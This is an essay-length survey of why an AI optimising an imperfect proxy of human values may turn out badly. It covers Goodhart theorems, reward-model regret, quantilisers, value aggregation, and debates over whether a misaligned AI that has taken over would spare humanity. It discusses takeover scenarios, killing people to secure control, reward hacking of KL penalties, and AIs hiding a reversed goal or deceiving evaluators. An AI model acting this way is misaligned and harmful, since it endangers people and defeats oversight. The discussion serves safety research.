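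If no attribute can go below zero, we can calculate the final outcome. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. An AI whose proxy includes only two of the four attributes will raise those to about 7.1 each and let the others fall to zero, for a total of 14.1, or 71 percent of the best result. With twenty attributes and one missing from the proxy, the same calculation gives 97.5 percent.

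The second theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for instance, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it takes. Then, however low a level of welfare is chosen, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually take people below it if the attributes can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the AI searches. A design with 95 percent coverage could be almost perfect or ruinous, and a developer can't tell which from the coverage figure alone. They also need to know how bad the missing attribute can get and how much the AI gains by making it worse.

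Adding the missing attributes does not fully solve the problem. Cross and colleagues considered proxies that reward everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They imagined an AI that runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it might buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to people who hate them. Such a proxy still avoids waste, because the AI always reaches an outcome where it couldn't improve one attribute without reducing another. At worst, it chooses the efficient outcome that people like least.

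Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that some remedies work. In one, the AI holds every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This would be hard to build, because the developer would have to protect attributes that nobody thought to list.

The other remedy is to let people keep revising the proxy. This fails if the AI destroys omitted attributes for negligible gains, since the best response is then to switch it off at once. Revision can work if the AI is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute only when this helps its score, and if it changes the world no faster than people can react. People can then give it a proxy made of the attributes they currently care about most, let it improve the world a little, and update the proxy before the improvement turns into a loss.

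When the two remedies are combined, the proxy in each round includes only the attribute that people would most like to increase and the one they would least mind reducing, given the resources each requires. Everything else stays constant. Under some standard assumptions about the shapes of the value and resource functions, this process converges on the best possible state. A proxy that covers two attributes out of twenty can therefore do better than one that covers nineteen, if people can revise the first but not the second. The proof depends on the AI never obstructing the revisions.

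### Light and heavy tails

A proxy that includes everything we value can still contain random errors. Whether strong optimisation then ruins the result depends largely on how often very large errors occur.

If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall. If they have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one probably has nearly all of it and the other is probably not rich. Height has a light-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so a large total usually comes from a single extreme value.

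In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a proxy score as the sum of true value and an independent error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, choosing options with ever higher scores produces ever higher true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value is not, the average true value of the chosen options falls back toward what a random choice would give as their scores rise. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

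Suppose an option's score is the sum of its true value and an error, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 10 has, on average, a true value of 5 and an error of 5, so it is still excellent. Now suppose that one option in ten thousand has an error larger than 10. Ordinary variation produces a score above 10 in fewer than one in a trillion options, so practically every option that scores that high does so because of a huge error, and its true value is on average no higher than that of an option picked at random.

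"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because an average option is not a disaster if ordinary options are tolerable. The result amounts to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak form of the law. The strong form requires a link between large errors and low value, which the independence assumption rules out. Kwa and colleagues say the assumption seems to fail in practice.

Majka and El-Mhamdi studied what happens when value and error are linked. They found that the link does little harm when both follow bell curves and value varies more than error. As optimisation gets stronger, the scores of the top-scoring options gradually stop showing which of them is better, but the true value of those options keeps rising, so they call this case benign. They also built an example in which large errors tend to go with low value. There, optimisation drives the true value down to zero, its minimum, and does so faster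 when the errors have a lighter tail. Light-tailed errors are therefore not safe in general.

With a powerful AI, the plans that a proxy overrates most might be those that deceive the people scoring them, and those plans may well be worse than average.

### Low training error, high regret

Developers today mostly learn a proxy from data. They train a reward function, which scores what an AI does, and then train the AI to score highly. Regret is the true value lost when the AI follows the learned reward instead of the true one. A reward function with a tiny error on its test data may still lead to large regret.

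An average error doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If a test samples a million options equally, an average error of one ten-thousandth of a point could mean that 999,999 scores are exact and one is wrong by 100 points. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test only establishes accuracy on the kind of data it contains, and that optimising the reward necessarily moves the AI towards different data. An AI that is better at finding high scores moves further from the data the developer checked.

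Watching a trained AI behave well is not enough to show that it has the right values. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the AI has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the AI always goes there and looks perfectly aligned. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

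Both groups therefore tried to measure the distance between two reward functions directly. The average difference in points doesn't work for this. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a huge difference without changing the best behaviour. If the rewards are tiny, reversing every sign produces only a small difference, even though the AI would then pursue the opposite.

The EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues proposed, first removes bonuses that can't affect which behaviour is best. It then measures how well the two rewards correlate over a broad sample of the moves an AI could make. They proved that regret is at most a constant times this distance, so it falls to zero as the distance does. But the constant grows with the mismatch between the sample and what the optimised AIs do. In a small world with 32 states and 4 actions, the mismatch factor for a uniform sample can be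 as high as 4,096. At that factor, a correlation of 0.95 between the rewards would give a bound larger than any possible regret.

Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC, a family of distances between reward functions that takes account of how actions lead from one state to another. A STARC distance gives an upper bound on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst possible behaviour. It also gives a lower bound, so if the distance is large, some change in behaviour does not lower the proxy reward but does substantial harm by the true reward. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random small worlds, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with actual regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

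In a way, this answers Wentworth's question. Value is not fragile under STARC, because two rewards are close only if they lead to similar results. A developer who knew that a design's STARC distance from human values was small enough could launch it with confidence. But calculating that distance requires the true reward function, and a developer who had that wouldn't need a proxy. Even in a simulated robot arm where the true reward was known, sampling noise gave an estimated distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose real distance was zero. The same method gave 1.7 for a reward and its opposite.

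### When a small error stays small

In some problems, a small error in the target does very little harm, and perfect optimisation does not make it worse. Suppose a room is worth 100 points at 21 degrees and loses the square of the number of degrees by which its temperature differs from that. A thermostat that aims for 22 degrees loses one point, and one that aims for 21.5 loses a quarter of a point. These losses are small because value changes very little near a smooth peak.

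*Formalizing the fragility of values*, an undated research note, contrasts this kind of case with a proxy that has a minus sign in front, a one-character mistake that leads to the worst possible result. The note predicts that a significant share of the approximate values real AI systems might end up with would be catastrophic under strong optimisation, and that a significant share would be fine.

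Wentworth sketched how the smooth case might extend to many dimensions. Near the best state of the world, value falls steeply in some directions and gently in others. If a proxy is slightly wrong about the colour of the walls, nobody minds much, but a similar error about the oxygen in the air could kill everyone in the room. The danger depends on whether the AI can move the world in the steep directions. Wentworth warned that this toy model has a very long list of problems.

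*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example that shows the need to check more than smoothness. In the example, an agent can reach a valuable goal only by going through an unpleasant step, and after each success it has to wait a long time before it can try again.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, the unpleasant step that leads to it loses 1 point, and the wait lasts about 1,000 turns. The best plan is to keep repeating the cycle, which earns about 0.1 points per turn. Suppose also that the proxy is right about everything except the unpleasant step, which it scores at 5 points because the step leads to something good. The AI can then collect 5 proxy points per turn by staying at that step forever. It never reaches the goal, and its true score is −1 point per turn, the worst possible.

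The proxy is off by only 6 points on a scale of about 100. The 2e bound still holds, since it allows a loss of 12 points per turn and the AI has lost 1.1. But the results the AI can achieve all lie between −1 and 0.1, so the error is more than five times the largest difference its choices can make. A developer should compare a proxy's error with the range of attainable results, which may be much narrower than the range of scores.

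Learning from people can also produce this sort of error. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues proved that a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can confuse the two, because those choices depend partly on what people expect to happen later. Grace was right that learning avoids the gaps in a written list, but it can introduce systematic errors of its own, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

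### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, later argued that for a sufficiently capable AI, almost any fixed proxy that judges only outcomes will lead to disaster. They attribute the danger to the AI's competence. In their example, a humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

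They then ask how many bits of information about human preferences a proxy must contain before optimising it is safe. In their theorem, the minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The second arises because an AI can't reach most outcomes in any particular situation, so the proxy has to cover many safe ones. If a capable AI could reach a given outcome in only one situation in a million, the second factor is a million. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that the proxy might need millions or billions of times as much.

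The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one is terrible teaches the AI nothing about the next. Human preferences are related to one another, and anyone who knows that a famine would be bad in one country knows that it would be bad in another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement stays enormous. But their extension still allows no learning from one group to another. Grace's case for learned values depends on this kind of generalisation, which they leave for future work.

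Other researchers have begun to study that generalisation directly. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the true objective as something that many proxies each partly capture. It studies whether an AI trained on some of these proxies also does well on ones it has never seen. Success on unseen proxies would give a developer better evidence than a high score on a single proxy, but a powerful optimiser could still find outcomes that all of the proxies score wrongly.

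### Milder optimisation

If the harm comes from optimising too hard, a developer with an imperfect proxy could build an AI that optimises less. Marklund and colleagues proved that, in their model, even with very little information about human preferences, some proxy will do better than an uninformed policy as long as the AI optimises it gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' law.

One design for an AI that optimises less strongly is the quantiliser, which Cross and colleagues credit to a 2016 paper by Taylor. Instead of taking the top-rated option, it picks at random from a top fraction set by the developer, such as the top few percent. In the million-option example, a quantiliser that chooses from the top 30 percent has 300,000 candidates, of which 50,000 are flawed. It avoids the flawed ones five times out of six, and the average true value of its choices is 72, compared with zero for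 the full optimiser and 48 for a random choice.

A quantiliser that picks at random from the top fraction q of options makes any given option at most 1/q times as likely as a random choice from all the options would. The risk of disaster therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q. With q at 30 percent, a 5 percent risk becomes at most 17 percent. This holds wherever the flawed options lie in the ranking, so the developer doesn't need to find them.

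The guarantee depends on random choice being fairly safe. A developer also has to choose the fraction without knowing how many options are flawed. In the example, a quantiliser restricted to the top 5 percent would pick a flawed option every time. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If an AI had a five in six chance of avoiding a flawed option each time, it would avoid one in all of ten independent decisions only 16 percent of the time.

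Language-model developers already use a different form of restraint. They start with a base model that imitates human text, train it to earn a high reward, and penalise it for behaving too differently from the base model. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the trained model often does things that the base model would almost never do.

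Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the reward has heavy tails. Suppose one strange reply earns a million points by mistake. A model that gives it once in a thousand replies, and otherwise behaves exactly as before, raises its average reward by a thousand points. With heavy tails, such replies are not rare enough in the base model for the penalty to prevent this. The trained model can then have an enormous reward and almost no divergence from the base model, while being no more useful. The penalty does work if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value.

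Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 replies from a chat model looked light-tailed, and an automated search for text with unusually high scores didn't find anything a model could easily exploit. This is reassuring about those two models, but both were small, and later reward models could behave differently. Kwa and colleagues suggest capping the reward, which rules out this particular failure. A cap would not help in the railway example, where scores already stop at 1 and the crash only has to score highest.

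Milder optimisation makes an AI less useful, even when it works. People want a superintelligence because it could find plans that nobody would otherwise try, such as a way to cure a disease that human researchers can't treat. Such plans are very rare among the things a person or a base model would do, so an AI that stays close to ordinary behaviour will seldom find them.

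## What happens to a value that is missing or weakly held

An AI that strongly optimizes an incomplete proxy can drive whatever the proxy omits down to its lowest level. How much people lose depends on how the missing good combines with the other things they value. The loss also differs if the AI values the good slightly rather than not at all.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among 20 goods that matter equally to people. A perfectly Friendly AI would give each good 5 units. An AI that values only 19 of the goods, or 95 percent of them, would give each of those about 5.26 units and the remaining one nothing.

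Total value here is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, so a good's first unit adds more than its fifth. The best possible total is 20 × √5, or 44.7. The flawed design reaches 19 × √(100/19), or 43.6, which is 97.5 percent of the best (the square root of 0.95). It loses less than 5 percent because it gives the ignored good's share to the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gave the same figure for one missing attribute out of twenty.

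If total value is instead the product of the 20 amounts, the flawed design scores zero. The loss is smaller if the AI values the twentieth good a little. If it gives that good 1 unit and splits the other 99 evenly among the rest, it achieves 44 percent of the best product. With a tenth of a unit, it achieves 5 percent. But the product falls sharply when every good is slightly short. An AI that delivers 95 percent of the ideal amount of each good gets 97.5 percent of the best sum but only 36 percent of the best product.

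Adding goods together implies that one can substitute for another, as in the phone-book comparison, while multiplying them makes each a condition for enjoying the rest. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) supports multiplying with the example of someone who has close relationships, material comfort and good health apart from chronic pain. This person is one problem away from the best life available today, yet their wellbeing may be closer to the average person's than to that of someone who has everything. The example shows that one bad thing can outweigh many good ones, but it doesn't settle which formula is right, because adding can also account for this life if the pain counts as a large negative.

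Human values probably mix the two forms. If Yudkowsky's three critical values multiply everything else and the other seventeen add up, a design that lacks a critical value produces a worthless future. A design with 95 percent coverage would then have a 15 percent chance of producing a worthless future and an 85 percent chance of producing a nearly ideal one.

A developer cannot determine by measurement which formula to use. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which proposes judging economies by several dimensions of human flourishing, concedes that every rule for combining the dimensions involves an ethical judgment. It recommends looking for decisions that come out the same under any plausible set of weights. The decision to launch a design that lacks one good out of twenty fails this test, because the design looks excellent if values add and disastrous if they multiply.

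### A great future as a narrow target

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill wrote *No Easy Eutopia* for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future. The paper examines how many of humanity's possible futures, if it survives, would be close to the best.

They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. Extinction counts as 0, and a future that would come about only if things went exceptionally well counts as 1. Another future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it scores at least 0.9. This scale is the same as realised value with extinction as the baseline.

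Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. If this world is not even mostly great, then an even gamble between the best future and extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is hard to believe, and add that judging a gamble better doesn't oblige anyone to take it. They still conclude that such a world could easily fall below 0.5 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1.

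One of their reasons is that a single flaw can be both enormous and hard to notice. Past societies practised slavery and subjugated women, and often even the victims did not see that this was wrong. People in a rich and contented future might own billions of digital minds. Or they might fill their world with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a terrible waste if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. If only experience matters, a future of striving and achievement could be the wasteful one, so neither choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

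Forethought models the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.03, and a future worth 0.034 is in the top quarter. Fewer than one in a thousand futures are mostly great. A future with a high average score across the factors can still be worth little if one score is very low. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* gives the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

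These figures describe futures that nobody has steered towards the best outcome, so they are evidence that good futures are rare, not that futures close to a good one are bad. A nearly Friendly design can be modelled by setting every factor to 0.95. The future is then worth 0.77 with five factors, 0.36 with twenty and 0.006 with a hundred. A developer who accepts the model still has to count the factors, and nobody knows how to do that.

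Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on the risks of advanced AI, raised a related problem in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay. If value is the product of very many fragile factors, fixing one of them leaves a future that still fails on the others. The fix might make the future ten times more valuable, but only by raising it from a ten-billionth of the best outcome to a billionth. Shulman concluded that most of the value at stake is in worlds where things tend to go right together, and that people should concentrate on preventing whatever would disrupt those worlds. MacAskill agreed that this holds for a hundred factors but thought it might not for five.

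Moorhouse replied that the expected future can improve greatly if the factors rise and fall together, even if no single factor improves on average. With five independent factors the expected value is 1/32, but if all five always take the same value it is 1/6. An AI that works out human values by studying people might have this property, since it would get most factors right or most of them wrong depending on whether its method was sound. Its results would be better on average than those of a design with independent faults, though more of them would be extreme.

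Another critique, *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, objects that a model with factors between 0 and 1 cannot represent a future worse than extinction, such as a society that spreads suffering across the universe. The model is therefore too optimistic about some near misses.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed for the arrangements that do. They therefore do not infer that a great future is unlikely just because few possible futures are great. Goertzel made the same reply to the argument about random minds.

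### Moral views that are easy or hard to satisfy

How close a future comes to the best possible one also depends on the moral view used to judge it. In an essay, Forethought calls a view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures count as nearly the best under it, and "fussy" if only a narrow range do. Forethought examines the main moral views and finds nearly all of them fussy.

On a linear view, putting twice the resources to the same good use produces twice the value. The part of the universe that humanity could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The resources must also go to the right use. Forethought expects the best use of a given amount of matter and energy to be far better than almost any other, just as a few cities and fortunes are far larger than the rest.

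Many people find this absurd and think that value has an upper limit. Forethought replies that a limit on the value of the whole universe changes little. If the universe is vast and contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and value is nearly linear over such a small change. To have much effect, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes. Even then, it matters whether the view limits good and bad separately or subtracts the bad from the good first.

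The same future can get very different scores under these views. Suppose an AI settles every star within reach, filling 95 percent of them with wonderful lives and 5 percent with lives so bad that each cancels out one wonderful life. On a linear view, this future is worth 0.90. Now suppose value has an upper limit, and one happy solar system is enough to get halfway there. If the bad is subtracted from the good before the limit is applied, the surplus is so large that the future scores almost exactly 1. If good and bad have separate but equal limits, there is enough of each to reach its limit, so they cancel out and the future scores about 0, no better than extinction.

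Forethought takes the separate version further, arguing that a single star's worth of bad lives, out of about 10²² stars within reach, is enough to keep a future from being mostly great. A developer with this view should care much more about whether a design ever produces bad things than about how many good things it leaves out.

The view that subtracts first is the easygoing one, and Forethought thinks it has serious faults. On this view, if a million galaxies of happiness exactly offset a million galaxies of misery, adding one happy solar system would raise the future's total value from 0 to mostly great. A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary suggested avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, so that one more happy solar system would barely change the total. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed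 a view of this kind. He agreed that it solves this problem, but said the limit would still have to apply to humanity's own contribution, and that the view would probably favour near-term extinction.

Someone unsure which view is right might average their scores. In Forethought's illustration, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on each of two limited views and 0.0001 on a linear one, which average to 0.53. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. Forethought thinks it is larger on the linear view, and giving that view more weight would lower the average. So the disagreement between the graded and threshold views is partly about ethics, and better knowledge of AI would not remove it.

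### A value with 5 percent of the weight

The AI's formula for combining goods determines what happens to a value it holds weakly. Suppose it divides 100 units of resources between human welfare, weighted at 5 percent, and an unrelated goal, weighted at 95 percent.

If the AI's utility is linear in resources, each unit adds 0.05 when it goes to humans and 0.95 when it goes to the other goal, so the AI gives every unit to the other goal and humans get nothing. If its utility is logarithmic, each extra unit given to a goal adds less than the one before. When humans have h units and the other goal has x, the next unit adds about 0.05/h if it goes to humans or 0.95/x if it goes to the other goal. The AI does best when these two amounts are equal. With 100 units to divide, that happens at h = 5 and x = 95, so humans get 5 percent.

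The AI can also combine different curves for the two goals:

| Utility from human welfare | Utility from the other goal | Humans' share of 100 units | Humans' share of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | Square root | 0.28 | 28 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 5 | 500 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 81 | 9,981 |

The weights are the same in every row, but humans' share ranges from nothing to almost everything. When only the AI's interest in humans levels off, humans get a small fixed amount, however rich the AI becomes. When only its other goal levels off, the AI keeps 19 units for that goal and gives humans the rest. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith raised the possibility of giving AIs values that level off like this.

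A nearly Friendly design would reverse the weights, putting 95 percent on human welfare. The logarithmic AI would then give humans 95 units, as the graded view predicts. The linear AI would give them all 100, because their share jumps from nothing to everything when the weight on their welfare passes 50 percent.

That threshold, however, depends on how much of each goal a unit of resources can produce. If a unit produces twenty times as much of the other goal as of human welfare, the linear AI values using it for human welfare at 0.95 and for the other goal at 20 × 0.05 = 1, so humans get nothing. A weight of 95 percent is safe only if nothing else the AI values takes far fewer resources to produce than human welfare does.

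### Whether a little care would spare humanity

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that even a badly misaligned AI might let people live, because it would give up so little by sparing them. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he estimated that once an AI had taken over, killing everyone could increase its resources by only one part in a billion, or perhaps a trillion. Most of that gain would come from expanding into space sooner, since keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month.

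Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on showing respect to gods they don't believe in. They also care a little about what weaker creatures want, which he called kindness, and he estimated that they devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. Humans are our only example of minds this intelligent, so he thought it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind. He also thought that an AI with many messy preferences would have many chances to end up with a kind one.

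He objected to treating death as practically certain, but he still thought an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions, because AIs might kill people to win a conflict or might have some other preference about humans that led them to do it.

Christiano's argument works only if the AI values the first small amount of human welfare much more than later amounts, as in the table's fourth row, and if that first amount is enough to keep people alive. A preference that existing people should survive meets both conditions, because a habitable planet satisfies it completely. An AI with linear utility and a billionth of its weight on human welfare would give people nothing, for the same reason as the AI with 5 percent.

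Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argued against a cruder version of the view that AIs would let humanity survive because sparing it would take few resources. This version held that AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but will not give you $77, the same fraction of his wealth, just because he can afford it.

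Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity. One added that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, and that people agree to this more readily than they give gifts. Yudkowsky had tried to preempt such objections by explaining that his point was narrow. Arnault could spend $77 on anything, but whether he would depends on what he wants and very little on his wealth. Yudkowsky added that if developers could make an AI care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

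This doesn't refute Christiano, who argued that the AI might have the necessary preference. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* is similarly about an AI that is truly indifferent to people. Both camps accept that an indifferent AI would probably kill everyone and that one with the right preference could spare people while giving up little. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have that preference.

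Soares and Yudkowsky's main reply is that an AI that cared weakly would probably care about the wrong thing. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish between giving an AI all human values at a low weight and giving it only some of them. In the first case, people might get a small but good future once the AI had satisfied its other goals. They expect something closer to the second. They describe how things could go wrong even if an AI spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

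Christiano thought this made helping sound harder than it is. He argued that someone who wants to help a weaker creature, and sees that it hates the help, will try something else. He also thought that respecting what people say they want should be enough to avoid killing them, even if the AI never works out what they would want after long reflection. Soares answered that people might approve of each step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and change them to suit itself, instead of killing them.

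Christiano has the stronger argument about survival. In most of the failures on the website's list, at least some people stay alive for a long time, and "don't kill us" is a much simpler request than "give us the future we would choose on reflection". Soares and Yudkowsky's examples are better evidence that a little care would not secure a good future than that it would not keep people alive.

Even care of the right kind may be too weak to keep humans alive. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguished caring a little from caring enough. An AI willing to pay one dollar for your survival could not save you for that amount if other machines were dismantling the planet for materials, because air, food and a protected habitat would cost more. In the table's fourth row, humans receive 0.05 units however much the AI owns, so they die if a habitat requires 0.06 units.

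Human kindness may also be a poor guide to an AI's. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024) observed that people range from the Buddha to Stalin, and that a language model trained to imitate them could behave like either in the right circumstances. Christiano found a difference in timing more persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He thought this continued training might remove the AI's kindness, but only if kindness made it perform worse in training.

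Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) assumes that badly misaligned AIs have already seized practically all power. It gives an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care a little or because others might reward them for it. If they do, it gives about a 20 percent chance that the motive isn't enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, might be racing one another to expand, or might neglect something that matters so little to them. Together these figures give roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

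That covers only deaths from industrial expansion. AIs might also kill people to make a takeover easier, and a tiny motive to spare them would hardly affect that decision. With all causes included, Redwood estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover and expects about half of all people to die.

These numbers are guesses, and other people's differ widely. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader put the chance that the AI would acquire such a preference in training at only 1 percent, because developers who could instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Most of the rest came from the chance that the AI would expect to meet aliens who wanted humans kept alive. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* develops that possibility, arguing that an AI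 might spare humanity because of how future observers could judge it. This motive doesn't depend on the AI's values being nearly right, so it gives a developer no reason to prefer a 95 percent design to an 80 percent one.

A nearly Friendly AI should have much more than a trillionth of its motivation directed at people. Redwood thinks that if keeping people alive were among an AI's top priorities, this could greatly reduce deaths from both the takeover and expansion. On survival alone, then, a nearly Friendly AI has an advantage, provided it values the people who exist and not some altered version of them.

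### Survival and a good future

Humanity could survive with a small share of the universe and still lose nearly everything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares AIs' possible attitude to humanity with how people might treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them were easy and safe, but that much goodwill wouldn't lead anyone to hand them the planet. If AIs had similarly limited goodwill towards humanity and kept their values stable, humanity could remain powerless forever.

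Soares and Yudkowsky say that confining people to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because those people could have filled the stars. Readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* disagreed about how bad it would be to live as an AI's pets. One thought it clearly better than death, and noted that many people today depend on others and still have lives worth living. Another replied that pets have no say in their own lives.

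*No Easy Eutopia* illustrates how large this disagreement could be. If the terrarium were as good as common-sense utopia, Forethought's illustrative scores would put it at 0.8 on a moral view with a low limit on value and 0.0001 on a linear one. A design that reliably secured such a world would achieve most of what a perfect design could on the first view but almost none of it on the second, where the survivors' happiness would hardly affect the score.

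A future can also be good even if humanity does not survive. Forethought counts the end of humanity as extinction only if no morally valuable successor takes its place. An AI that cared about happiness, knowledge and friendship, but not about any particular person, might replace humanity with beings who had more of all three. On some views, that would be close to the best possible future, even though everyone alive at the launch would have died. An AI meant to benefit the people who launch it therefore needs a separate commitment to them, and a high score on general human values does not show that it has one.

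## Near misses that could be worse than complete failure

An AI might also replace humanity with miserable beings, and a universe full of them would be worse than an empty one. On the near-miss view, an almost Friendly design is more likely to produce such a universe than a design that fails completely.

The usual example of complete failure is a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have little reason to keep any minds in existence, so the outcome would have about zero value. An AI whose goals concern human minds would preserve or create them in enormous numbers. If it were wrong about what is good for them, they might live in bad conditions for as long as the AI could keep them alive.

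### Tomasik's two cases

Brian Tomasik described two near misses in an undated essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In the first, SignFlip, an AI has a perfect copy of humanity's utility function and instructions to maximise it. A cosmic ray then flips one bit in the machine's memory, putting a minus sign in front of the function. The AI now minimises what people value, which by definition leads to the worst future it can reach. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, though he worries slightly more that a programmer could get a minus sign wrong.

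In the second case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects this universe to contain far less suffering than the one in SignFlip, because the AI causes it by accident rather than on purpose.

If "95 percent friendly" means that the proxy ranks 95 percent of outcome pairs correctly, the design in MisconfiguredMinds could easily qualify. A reversed utility function ranks every pair wrong, and is close to a perfect design only in that a tiny change to the code turns one into the other. A developer would probably notice a fully reversed goal in the first round of tests, so SignFlip is mainly a danger if the reversal happens later or the AI can hide it. The fault in MisconfiguredMinds would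 be harder to catch because the AI does almost everything else right.

Tomasik gives an example from ordinary life. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an emailed security warning that seemed to come from Google. Charles Delavan meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into Podesta's account. Either a correct answer or an unintelligible one would have prevented this.

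Complete failure can also involve suffering. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists several ways an indifferent AI might cause it. The AI might run its factories with worker programs that can suffer, simulate the evolution of life to learn about aliens, or fight other AIs for territory. A paperclip maximiser would keep these activities to a minimum, since they use resources that could become paperclips. But an AI whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip could use the rest of the universe's resources for them.

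For similar reasons, Tomasik doubts that near misses cause more suffering overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds may have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst forms of agony, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate any agony that helped it make paperclips.

### A minefield and a pit

A software developer made a related argument on LessWrong in *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* (2012; FAI means Friendly AI). The draft describes an AI that truly loves humanity, decides that people need putting down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that makes them intensely happy until they die. In another of its examples, an AI cuts each person's brain in half to satisfy the slightly different desires of the two hemispheres. The developer compares the space around a Friendly design to a minefield. Programmers usually run their code to see what happens, and the developer compares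 doing that here to using a mine detector that works by hitting the ground.

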